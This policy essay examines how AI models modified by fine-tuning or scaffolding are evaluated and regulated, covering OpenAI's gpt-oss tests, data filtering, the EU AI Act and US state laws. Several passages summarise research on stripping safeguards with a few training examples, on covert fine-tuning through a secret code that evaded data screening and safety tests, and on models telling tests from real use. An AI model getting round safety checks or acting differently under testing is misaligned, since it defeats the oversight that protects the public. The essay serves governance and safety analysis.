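OpenAI tested how dangerous a skilled modifier could make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity, and to stop refusing dangerous requests.

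In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the modified model no longer refused to answer. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3, one of the company's closed models, by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. On four more tests, which SecureBio, a non-profit, helped to run, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model.

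The cybersecurity training achieved little. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Every model scored zero on simulated computer networks unless the testers gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, that the training didn't fix.

OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, its label for models that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified gpt-oss also fell short of that threshold. This contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

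The test was much more informative than checking whether the released version refused bad requests. But OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited and their scaffolding simple, so a determined modifier might do better. The result also applies to only one model, from 2025. In a later analysis, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

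### Safeguards that survive further training

Later training can weaken a model's safeguards, even when the modifier doesn't intend it. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that withstand further training, such as keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion *parameters* (adjustable numbers, including the model's weights). For some models, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged suspect documents with a list of keywords, and in one version they then used a small AI classifier to select which of those to remove. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did much worse than the others on questions about the dangerous topics, but about as well on unrelated subjects.

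The researchers then trained the filtered models on about 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The models resisted regaining the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly weakened the safeguards the team had added to other models for comparison.

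But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool, so scaffolding can restore some of what the developer left out. Adding a second kind of safeguard helped, but no combination withstood every attack. The models were also small, and the tests measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

Mild filtering of training data may not be enough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

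Several studies in 2026 took the idea further:

- Filtering may work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that it reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in the larger ones, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with training that actively suppressed medical knowledge. At one billion parameters, the model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model with filtering alone to predict medical writing as well as an unfiltered model.
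- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the developer of a closed model could offer the public a filtered version and reserve the full one for trusted users.

Some biological AI models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of one such model, Evo 2, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. The protein study set out to measure how well this kind of filtering resists fine-tuning, which was not yet known.

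*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences but advises developers not to rely on it alone. Filtering makes a model harder to convert, as redesigning a pistol might, but most of the existing evidence comes from models far smaller than the most capable ones.

### Counting modified models

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. Many are modified versions of others, and the paper uses the site's records to draw their family trees.

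For example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants. People made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning it and 13 by *quantising* it, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Two of the fine-tuned models had descendants too, and the family spanned five generations. Some modifiers also merge several models into one, which then has more than one parent.

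*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that only about 7% of downloads go to models that have gone through two or more rounds of modification. A regulator that could trace a model back one step would therefore cover most downloads.

The records are often too poor for that. Only 67% of the models had a *model card*, a document describing a model's uses, performance and risks. Models with recorded relatives almost always had one, but a modified model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of modified models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". The trees also show only documented links. A modified model can look like an original if its uploader doesn't name the parent, and unpublished models don't appear at all.

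The modified model also had a different licence from its parent in 15% of about 320,000 recorded parent-child pairs. The change was usually from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. A developer that relies on its licence to control people who modify its model therefore can't assume that they will pass its conditions on to the next user.

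### Predicting the result of a modification

A company that fits a new wing to an aircraft can trace the loads through the structure and show that some parts are unaffected. AI developers have no comparable method for tracing the effects of fine-tuning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that researchers have not established which content leads to which capabilities even in the original training.

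The effects of scaffolding have also been hard to predict. Before running the GAIA tests, Starace publicly registered a prediction that the most capable models would gain less from better scaffolding. Instead, Opus 4.7, the most capable Anthropic model in the study, gained the most on the harder questions. More tools don't necessarily help, either. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which the software company Vercel cut an AI system's tools from 15 to 2 and the system's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

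How closely scaffolds agree on which models are best also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured this agreement with a score that is near 1 when scaffolds agree closely. The score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether AI systems can reproduce scientific results, but only 0.15 on a test of using websites. The second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.58.

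Tests of a base model with good scaffolding give a rough lower bound on what a modifier could get it to do. A developer can estimate the upper bound by modifying its own model, as OpenAI did, but the estimate may become outdated as tools and training methods improve. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Tests of the base model's refusals are a much poorer guide to how a fine-tuned version will behave. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists realistic testing against such tampering as an unsolved problem.

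### Evidence of harm

Public evidence of harm from modified models was scarce in 2025. Williams and colleagues named intimate image abuse, cyberattacks and bioterrorism as risks, and cited technical studies of how modification could increase them, but these studies don't measure how often modified models have hurt anyone. Williams and colleagues also noted that the British government planned a new criminal offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, which suggests it considered the threat more than theoretical.

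The Louisiana crash involving modified driving software may be a case where a modification caused physical harm, but investigators have not established whether it did.

There is better evidence that capable models could help people do harm if their safeguards failed. AISI found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Wallace and colleagues noted that people had already published versions of many open models with refusals removed. Neither finding shows that anyone used a modified model to cause such harm.

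The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that harm is rare. Aviation has mandatory defect reports and crash investigations, but someone can run a modified open-weight model on a private computer without leaving a record that others can see. The victim of a fraud or a fake image may never learn which model produced it, let alone whether anyone had modified the model.

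## How AI law treats a modified model

Few AI laws settle who is responsible for a model after someone other than its developer has changed it. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It has separate rules for *models*, which are trained networks, and *systems*, which are the products built around them, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. The Act assigns most duties to the *provider*, normally the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. A modifier can become the provider of a model, a system or both.

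### Changing a general-purpose model

A *general-purpose AI model* can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses *systemic risk*, so its provider must also assess and reduce the model's dangers, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

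Under the Act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out, the Act doesn't specify which changes do so or who must then comply. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

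If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other base model.

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary have to cover only the data used for it. But if the base model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risk.

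These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reads the guidelines as giving no such delay to a modifier who significantly changes one of these older models. A modifier could therefore have to comply before the original developer does.

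The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But they do set out how the Commission intends to enforce it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model with 100 billion parameters. A third of that is 10²⁵. A hospital group then fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of medical text, the equivalent of several thousand novels. For a large *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the Commission gives this approximation:

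training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The hospital group's fine-tuning therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰ operations, some 17,000 times less than the threshold.

The number of parameters is the same before and after modification, so it cancels out of the comparison. For a dense model, the modifier in effect meets the test by training on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. By the same formula, the developer in this example used about 50 trillion tokens, so the hospital group would need almost 17 trillion.

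If the hospital group could not estimate the original compute, its threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third as high, but still more than 5,000 times the compute the group used.

Scaffolding uses no training compute, so the hospital group could give the model web search, a memory and the ability to run programs without changing the compute total.

The guidelines also specify which compute to count for models with systemic risk. A company that generates private training data with an AI model must count the compute used to generate it, even for examples it later discards. It doesn't have to count compute used for safety tests. If it trains a small model to imitate a larger one, it can leave out the compute that went into the larger one, although the small model may gain many of the larger one's abilities.

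The Commission acknowledged that few modifications might meet the test at first, and expected the number to grow as modifiers used more compute.

### Changing a system or its purpose

Article 25 of the EU AI Act deals with *high-risk AI systems*, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement, or as safety components of regulated products. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, still treats a distributor, importer, user organisation or other third party as the provider of a high-risk system in certain circumstances, such as when it puts its own name or trademark on the system.

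The other circumstances concern modifiers more directly. A company becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) described these circumstances in June, shortly before the EU formally adopted the amendment. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a research organisation whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Both companies supported or contributed to the project, but Schnurr is solely responsible for the conclusions.

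A modification is substantial if it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose, and the provider did not plan for it in the original *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the rules. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its human resources department then uses the software to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. This is probably a substantial modification, so the retailer would need a new conformity assessment. As with an STC, it would not have to repeat tests on anything the change did not affect.

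Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software each year on recent applications, which could slightly alter how the software treats different groups of applicants. If the original provider planned for such retraining and assessed it in advance, the change is not substantial.

A company can also become a provider without changing a model's weights. If it connects a general-purpose chatbot to a program that reads CVs and returns a ranked shortlist, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because ranking applicants is a high-risk use. Article 25 can cover scaffolding that the compute test leaves out, but only if the finished system has a high-risk purpose under the Act. A scaffold doesn't qualify just because it makes a model better at breaking into computers.

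The original provider must give the new provider the information and technical access the new provider reasonably needs, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr found no direct duty on a modifier to tell the original provider about a change, so a developer with thousands of customers may not know which of them have become providers.

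The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Changes that Article 25 fits badly

Schnurr identifies several cases that the Commission's future guidance should address. In one, a hospital uses four AI systems from different suppliers. The first estimates how risky an operation will be, and two others use its score to suggest anaesthetic doses and to decide when to alert staff after surgery. The first supplier recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its original assessment allowed. The update makes the score more accurate for elderly patients, but the other systems may now receive scores outside the range their suppliers tested. Patients could be at greater risk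 even though nobody has made a substantial modification.

The rules also depend on someone choosing a system's purpose. An AI agent with broad access to a company's files and software might start doing high-risk work, such as comparing job applicants, as one step in a larger task. It's unclear whether the agent's developer or the company would then be responsible.

Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor changes amounts to a substantial one, which resembles the FAA's rule on cumulative changes to aircraft. But regular reviews would burden companies that update their software every few weeks.

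### Should risk count as well as compute?

Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a compute threshold misses some of the most dangerous changes. They give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech from the website 4chan. The original developer had no part in the change, and an ordinary chatbot is not a high-risk system, so unless the organisation is the new model's provider, nobody has to assess the danger.

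There is good evidence that a small change can do a lot of damage. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on just 10 examples, at a cost of less than $0.20.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add *consequence scanning*, a structured review of what could go wrong because of the change. A modifier would normally become the provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found a major risk. The modifier behind the 4chan chatbot would presumably become a provider on the second ground.

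Their test could also cover some scaffolding. A company might become a provider by connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files, but usually not by connecting it to the company's ordinary archives. Hacker and Holweg would leave most other failures to liability law and the rules on high-risk systems. If a factory worker is injured because an AI assistant relied on an outdated repair manual, for example, the fault lies in the choice of documents rather than in the model.

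The weakness of this proposal is that modifiers would have to judge their own changes. Many know too little about the base model to do that well, as Williams and colleagues found, and a company that wants to avoid the duties has a reason to conclude that its change is harmless. "Major risk" is also much harder to define than a fixed number of operations. Hacker and Holweg recognise part of this problem. They reject a stricter rule that would treat every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests proved otherwise, because many small companies could not run the tests.

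The Commission chose its threshold because it expects a modification using that much compute to change a model significantly. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that such a threshold is also clear and makes compliance more predictable. Many European businesses adapt existing models instead of building their own, and a spokesperson told The Stack that those making small changes should not be "unduly burdened" with all of a provider's duties. There are also far too many modified models for a regulator to examine individually.

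The guidelines, however, call the threshold indicative, and the underlying question is still whether the model has changed significantly. The European Commission could therefore decide that a small but dangerous fine-tune makes the modifier a provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on this answer would have reason to complain if the Commission later applied the broader test.

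The final guidelines also dropped a safeguard from the earlier draft that Hacker and Holweg were responding to. Under that draft, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work took a model's total compute past the systemic-risk threshold for the first time. Suppose the original training took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and a modifier adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold, but the modifier has used less than a third of the original amount. The draft would have covered this modifier, but the final compute test does not.

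I would keep the threshold for ordinary fine-tuning and add a short list of changes that count regardless of compute, such as deliberately removing safeguards from a model with systemic risk.

Such a list would be easier to apply than an open-ended risk review, but regulators would have to update it as new methods appeared.

### Compute as a weakening guide

Any compute threshold relies on a link between how much computation went into training a model and what the model can do, and that link is getting weaker. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

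backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the most capable ones may have used more. Kaplan also still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

The one-third test partly addresses this problem because it is relative. If a base model takes less compute to train, the threshold for modifying it falls too. But better algorithms also help modifiers, who may be able to make a significant change with a smaller share of the original compute. Some fine-tuning results from 2023 show that this share can already be tiny.

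Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to pace AI development partly by *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems, so it would also be of little use for judging modifiers, who usually start after that first stage.

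### American state laws

California nearly adopted a rule on modifiers in 2024. Under SB 1047, a company that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new one. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent severe harm from modified versions, including copies combined with other software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

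Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and focuses on original developers. It defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A *frontier developer* is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute to train such a model. On the most natural reading, the hospital group in the earlier example would not be a frontier developer even if its base model were a frontier model, because the group's own training used so little compute.

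SB 53 does cover changes that frontier developers make themselves. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial. The law therefore leaves much of that judgement to the companies.

The law covers scaffolding less fully. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If the model did contribute, its developer may have to consider the risk, but writing the other software does not make a company a frontier developer.

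New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model falls below that threshold, even if its modified version is dangerous.

Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, the first such requirement in a state law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could reveal whether a developer considers modification before releasing a model, but the state would not learn from it what a small modifier did afterwards.

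### The federal pre-release framework

A presidential order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By its terms, the order does not create a licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result works like one in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

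The government can learn from testing before release what the developer's version does, and perhaps what a skilled modifier could make of it, but that testing can't cover a change someone makes six months later. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether a company that fine-tunes a leading model is expected to submit its version too.

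Anthropic could withdraw its models because it ran them on servers it controlled. The same order would achieve much less against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Limits that developers set themselves

Where the law sets no rule, a developer can still set conditions by contract. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibits uses such as weapons development and requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the licence. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 was released need separate permission from Meta. If a modifier breaks the terms, Meta can end the licence and require the modifier to delete the model.

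OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people modify and redistribute the model with few conditions. The EU's AI Act gives some developers a reason to choose such terms. It exempts open-source models without systemic risk from certain documentation duties, but only if the licence lets people freely use, change and share them.

A licence deters only people who care about being sued. To sue, Meta would have to discover a breach and identify the person responsible, which is difficult if that person runs the model privately. Modifiers also do not always pass the conditions on, as the Hugging Face records showed.

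Developers have more control when they offer fine-tuning on their own servers. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said it would screen customers' training data for unsafe material. A developer can also test the finished model and refuse to run it. This control may affect who is legally responsible in Europe. Under the European Commission's guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the customer or the original developer made the modification.

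But screening can fail. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) taught GPT-4 a secret code through training examples that each looked harmless, then fine-tuned it to answer harmful requests written in that code. The model complied with 99% of harmful requests, and neither inspection of the training data nor standard safety tests detected the change.

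## Which mechanisms would work for modified AI models

Nobody has built an approval system for modified AI models like the one aviation has for modified aircraft. The closest proposal comes from Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford.

### The GovAI proposal

Three questions determine whether a modifier has any duties:

1. Do regulations already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties, because the aim is to reinforce the rules on developers without extending them to more models.
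2. Has the modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, either on purpose or knowingly? If so, it has duties.
3. If not, does it have other reasons to believe that the change could have raised the risk to an unacceptable level? If so, it also has duties.

Regulators could list warning signs for the third question. The original developer might have warned against that kind of change, the modified model might be much better at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the modifier might have used a lot of compute. A preprint by Williams and colleagues suggests setting the compute figure very high at first, perhaps at 10% of the threshold that brings original models under regulation. If that threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the figure for modifiers would be 10²⁴. The compute figure would be only one sign among several, unlike the European Commission's one-third test.

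A modifier with duties must register with the authority and explain which model it changed, how, and what it plans to do with the result. It must then show either that the change does not raise the risk to an unacceptable level, or that it has dealt with the risk, for example by adding safeguards or using the model only in a restricted environment. It may be able to rely on the developer's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the modified model stays within the limits of that argument, the modifier need not write a new one.

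The preprint compares this with the STC and concludes that a regulator should judge how a change affects the whole product and ask for more proof when the change is bigger. The proposal includes a duty to demonstrate safety but no equivalent of the certificate itself.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for everyone and binding duties for the original developers, who are fewer and better resourced than modifiers. Governments would add duties for modifiers only if modified models still caused enough harm to justify them. A footnote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also raises the possibility of different obligations for developers and modifiers.

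Regulators could require a developer to vet customers who want to fine-tune its model, monitor what they do, state which changes are safe, and leave a safety buffer for the improvements modifiers are likely to make. But a regulator with powers only over developers could not act directly against a dangerous modifier, and a developer might set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules bar it from doing itself. Cautious developers might also ban modification altogether or keep all users' chat logs. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these duties would be impractical for open-weight models.

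### What the older systems rely on

The rules on aircraft, vehicles and guns work best under five conditions:

- The regulator can find out who made a change.
- Tests can predict which changes will be dangerous.
- The modifier can get data on the original design.
- Someone keeps a record of every modified unit.
- Someone can stop people from using a modified product that turns out to be unsafe.

Fine-tuning on the developer's own servers meets most of these conditions. The developer knows which account ordered the work, has a record of each modified model and can switch any of them off. It also has plenty of the design data that the customer mostly lacks. Testing is the weak point, since researchers who taught GPT-4 a secret code got past the standard safety tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that leading models are increasingly able to tell a test from real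 use.

With open-weight models, the modifier has the weights, which is more than Boeing gave the companies that converted its 727s. But developers of these models rarely release their training data, and nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads a drawing. The other conditions are mostly unmet. A modifier can work anonymously, public records are incomplete, and as O'Brien and colleagues note, nobody can roll back every copy of a model that people have already downloaded. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Testing is also harder, because it has to cover anything a skilled person might turn the model into.

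Scaffolding around a hosted model falls in between. The developer can identify the account and cut it off, but it sees only the requests that reach its servers, so it may not know that an agent has been sending them for three days. Nobody keeps a register of scaffolds. A modifier who is cut off can connect the same software to another model. Tests are also less informative, because the developer's own scaffolding may be worse than the modifier's.

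Scaffolding may not legally count as a change to a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the European Commission's guidelines don't clearly define an AI model, so it is uncertain whether the rules cover some modified models.

### Sorting changes and approving the result

Aviation regulators ask whether the assumptions behind the original approval still hold after a modification. This test may be their most useful idea for AI because it can catch dangerous changes that look small. Suppose a developer judged its model safe by assuming that the model refuses to write malicious software and that a person approves each command it runs. A modifier would break the first assumption by training away the refusals, even if that took little compute, and the second by letting the model run unattended, even if the weights stayed the same.

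The main alternative is to sort changes by technique. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) classifies techniques partly by how much of the model they alter. A modifier that retrains the whole model should test everything again, while a change to a few layers might count as an amendment to an existing approval. This approach is easy to apply, but a small alteration can still remove a safeguard.

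Companies can also choose a technique to suit the rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company might steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so it can argue that it has not substantially modified the model. The effect on users may be the same. A test based on assumptions would treat both methods alike.

For this to work, developers would have to write down their assumptions in a form that others can check, and modifiers would have to apply them honestly. The duties that follow from a substantial change also matter. Hacker and Holweg propose that a company making a substantial change evaluate the risks before using the model, and that one making a minor change do an internal review and keep a record. This would create a middle level between having all of a provider's duties and having none.

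They also propose a voluntary repository of unmodified base models, so that investigators can check whether a fault was already in the original. Regulators could use it to deal with small changes that add up, by comparing the latest version with the original instead of the previous one.

Approving the whole altered product is harder. An STC is affordable because the original proof still counts for everything the change did not affect. AI developers can't trace which behaviours fine-tuning has left unaffected, so a strict equivalent of the STC would require repeating every safety test after every change. A model made by merging several others has no single original to compare it with, because its behaviour doesn't come from any one parent.

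The rules for generic drugs suggest a partial solution. The maker of a generic has to show that the drug is equivalent to the original, and Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could similarly show that its model meets the same safety benchmarks as the base model. The modifier could run the same automated tests on both models and investigate any differences. This is a good way to find lost safeguards, but it works less well for new abilities, which the original tests may not cover. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose that the developer test the base model in general use and the modifier test its version in its intended setting.

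Even with these savings, regulators could not approve every modified model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that testing how models respond to tampering is expensive, and that platforms such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. Full approval makes sense only for a small group of changes, such as removing safeguards from a highly capable model.

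### Safe limits and planned changes

AI developers could fairly easily copy the van maker's document for body builders. For each major risk, the developer would state that a safeguard will hold as long as nobody changes the weights, that it will hold under certain conditions, or that the developer makes no promise. A condition might be that the customer uses the developer's fine-tuning service and the resulting model passes a particular test. Williams and colleagues find a similar practice in American food law, which requires the maker of an additive to tell food producers how to use it safely.

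Most current documents are much less useful. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75% included some safety-specific information, but only 21% had an acceptable use policy. Many cards included a warning that the model might produce harmful content but did not describe how it had been tested or when its safeguards failed. Popular models were no better documented than the rest.

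Chae and colleagues propose a standard card for a model's safety information, covering which other models influenced it, how its developer trained it to behave safely, and how it performed in safety tests. A list of safe and unsafe changes would fit well on the same card.

Fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safeguards so easily that its developer might truthfully promise nothing about them. Honest modifiers could still learn from the document what they need to test. A regulator could reasonably demand firmer promises for fine-tuning on a hosted service, where the developer controls the process.

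For changes that a company makes repeatedly, regulators could approve a procedure in advance. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. The FDA can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The plan lists the changes the maker expects to make, such as retraining, how it will make them, and the criteria the result must meet. If the maker follows the plan, it doesn't need to apply again. FDA guidance recommends that the maker record any version that fails and not use it. The EU's AI Act has a similar allowance for retraining that a provider planned from the start.

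A plan suits AI better than aviation's approved model lists because it requires the company to test each result, while the lists rely partly on similarity. A developer that offers fine-tuning could run the tests automatically before letting a customer use the new model.

A few plans might cover many modifiers. Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which suggests that many people make the same sorts of changes. But the comparison used the models' descriptions and other public records, so it doesn't show that the models behave alike. A plan's tests can also miss problems, so the developer should still be able to withdraw a model that has passed them.

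### Recalls

Recalls work well for hosted models, because the developer can withdraw a faulty version from everyone at once. A regulator can't withdraw an open-weight model this way, but it could issue something like an airworthiness directive, ordering businesses to stop using a dangerous model or to install a corrected version. Hospitals and banks would probably comply, but the order would have little effect on someone who runs the model in secret.

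To send such an order to the right people, the regulator would need to know who uses which model. EU food law requires each business to know who supplied a product and who bought it, which lets investigators trace contamination in both directions. Williams and colleagues suggest adapting this to AI by having modifiers record which model they started from and how they changed it. Modifiers could also keep a list of their business customers.

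Technical methods may help when the records are missing. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes ways to infer which base model a modified model came from, and to put a hidden mark in the weights that survives some changes. A determined modifier can defeat both, so the framework treats hosting platforms as one of the main remaining points of control. Platforms can check who their users are and monitor how they use the models. Removing a dangerous model from a platform prevents new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies.

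A more ambitious idea is to encrypt the weights so that a model runs only after someone authorises it. This would give open models something like an off switch, but nobody has demonstrated it on a model the size of the leading ones.

### Conversion parts and convertible models

Britain's planned offence for AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material would make the product itself illegal, as the American law on conversion devices does. Lawmakers could extend the idea to tools for modifying models, such as an *adapter* (a small add-on trained separately and attached to an existing model) or a set of training examples designed to remove a model's refusals.

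Such parts are even easier to make at home than a 3D-printed Glock switch. A handful of examples can be enough to remove a model's safeguards, and an attacker can get a model with intact safeguards to write them. Many of the tools also have good uses, since safety researchers remove safeguards to learn what a model could do without them. A law covering only tools with no other purpose would miss many sellers, but a broader law could criminalize the researchers.

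A ban could still reduce the number of people with access to dangerous versions. Ordinary users don't need to know how to remove safeguards if a more skilled team publishes a model without them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people have already fine-tuned many open-weight models to do harmful tasks or disable their safeguards. A ban on publishing such models would give hosting platforms a clear reason to remove them. The case for a ban is strongest for models with no legitimate use, such as those made to create abuse imagery. It is much weaker for models that are good at hacking, because defenders need them too.

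Testing how easily people could convert a model is more promising, because it happens before the weights are public. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, would make such tests standard. Developers would then put each model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
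- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with precautions, such as releasing the model in stages or giving access only to vetted researchers.
- **Red:** the risk is unacceptable, so the developer holds the model back.

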